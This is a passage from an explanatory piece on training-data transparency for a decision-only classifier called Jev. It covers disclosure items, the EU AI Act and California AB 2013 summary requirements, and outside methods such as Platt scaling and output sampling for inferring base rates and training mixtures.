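- the filters, weights and limits that the company applied, and the shares before and after
- every public benchmark whose questions, from any split, were in the training data
- the general model that training started from, if there was one
- the population of cases on which the company measured calibration, with the results

The share of yes answers would let users apply the label-shift formula, and the list of benchmarks would confirm or rule out the suspicion about Jev's MMLU score. An outside auditor could also search the private data for test questions and publish only the counts.

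Current law requires much less. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under its recitals, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. Enforcing those rights doesn't require label shares. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Jev returns decisions and no text, so it is unclear whether either law applies to it.

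### What can outsiders learn by testing?

The only tests in the table that outsiders can run on Jev itself are changing the base rate and collecting new data. The others require retraining the model.

Outsiders can also estimate the training mixture of models that write text. Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted the results by type. For models with published data, the share of web-like text in the output had a correlation of 0.916 with the share of web pages in the training data. This method doesn't work on Jev, which doesn't write text.

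A classifier's probabilities give some information about its training data. In a yes/no task, a user can fit Platt scaling to labelled cases and look at the fitted slope, A, and intercept, B. If A is close to 1, the error is mostly a base-rate shift. For example, if B is −2.94 on mail that is 5% spam, the probabilities fit a population in which half the mail is spam. If A is far from 1, the classifier is also over- or underconfident, and this estimate of the base rate is unreliable. Even a clear result doesn't establish the base rate of the training data, because a training method that distorts probabilities could produce the same B.

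Averaging the outputs on unlabelled cases is a poorer guide to the training shares. Iqbal and colleagues found that Jev gave neutral an average probability of 41.0% on the financial sentences, although 59.5% of them were neutral. This shows a bias against the neutral label on that dataset, but the training shares can't be inferred from it because the average depends on the sentences as well as on Jev's training.

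The interface also limits what outsiders can discover. Hayes and colleagues reported that Jev did not accept images, so they tested it only on text. TypeSafe AI has since revealed that Jev could process images.
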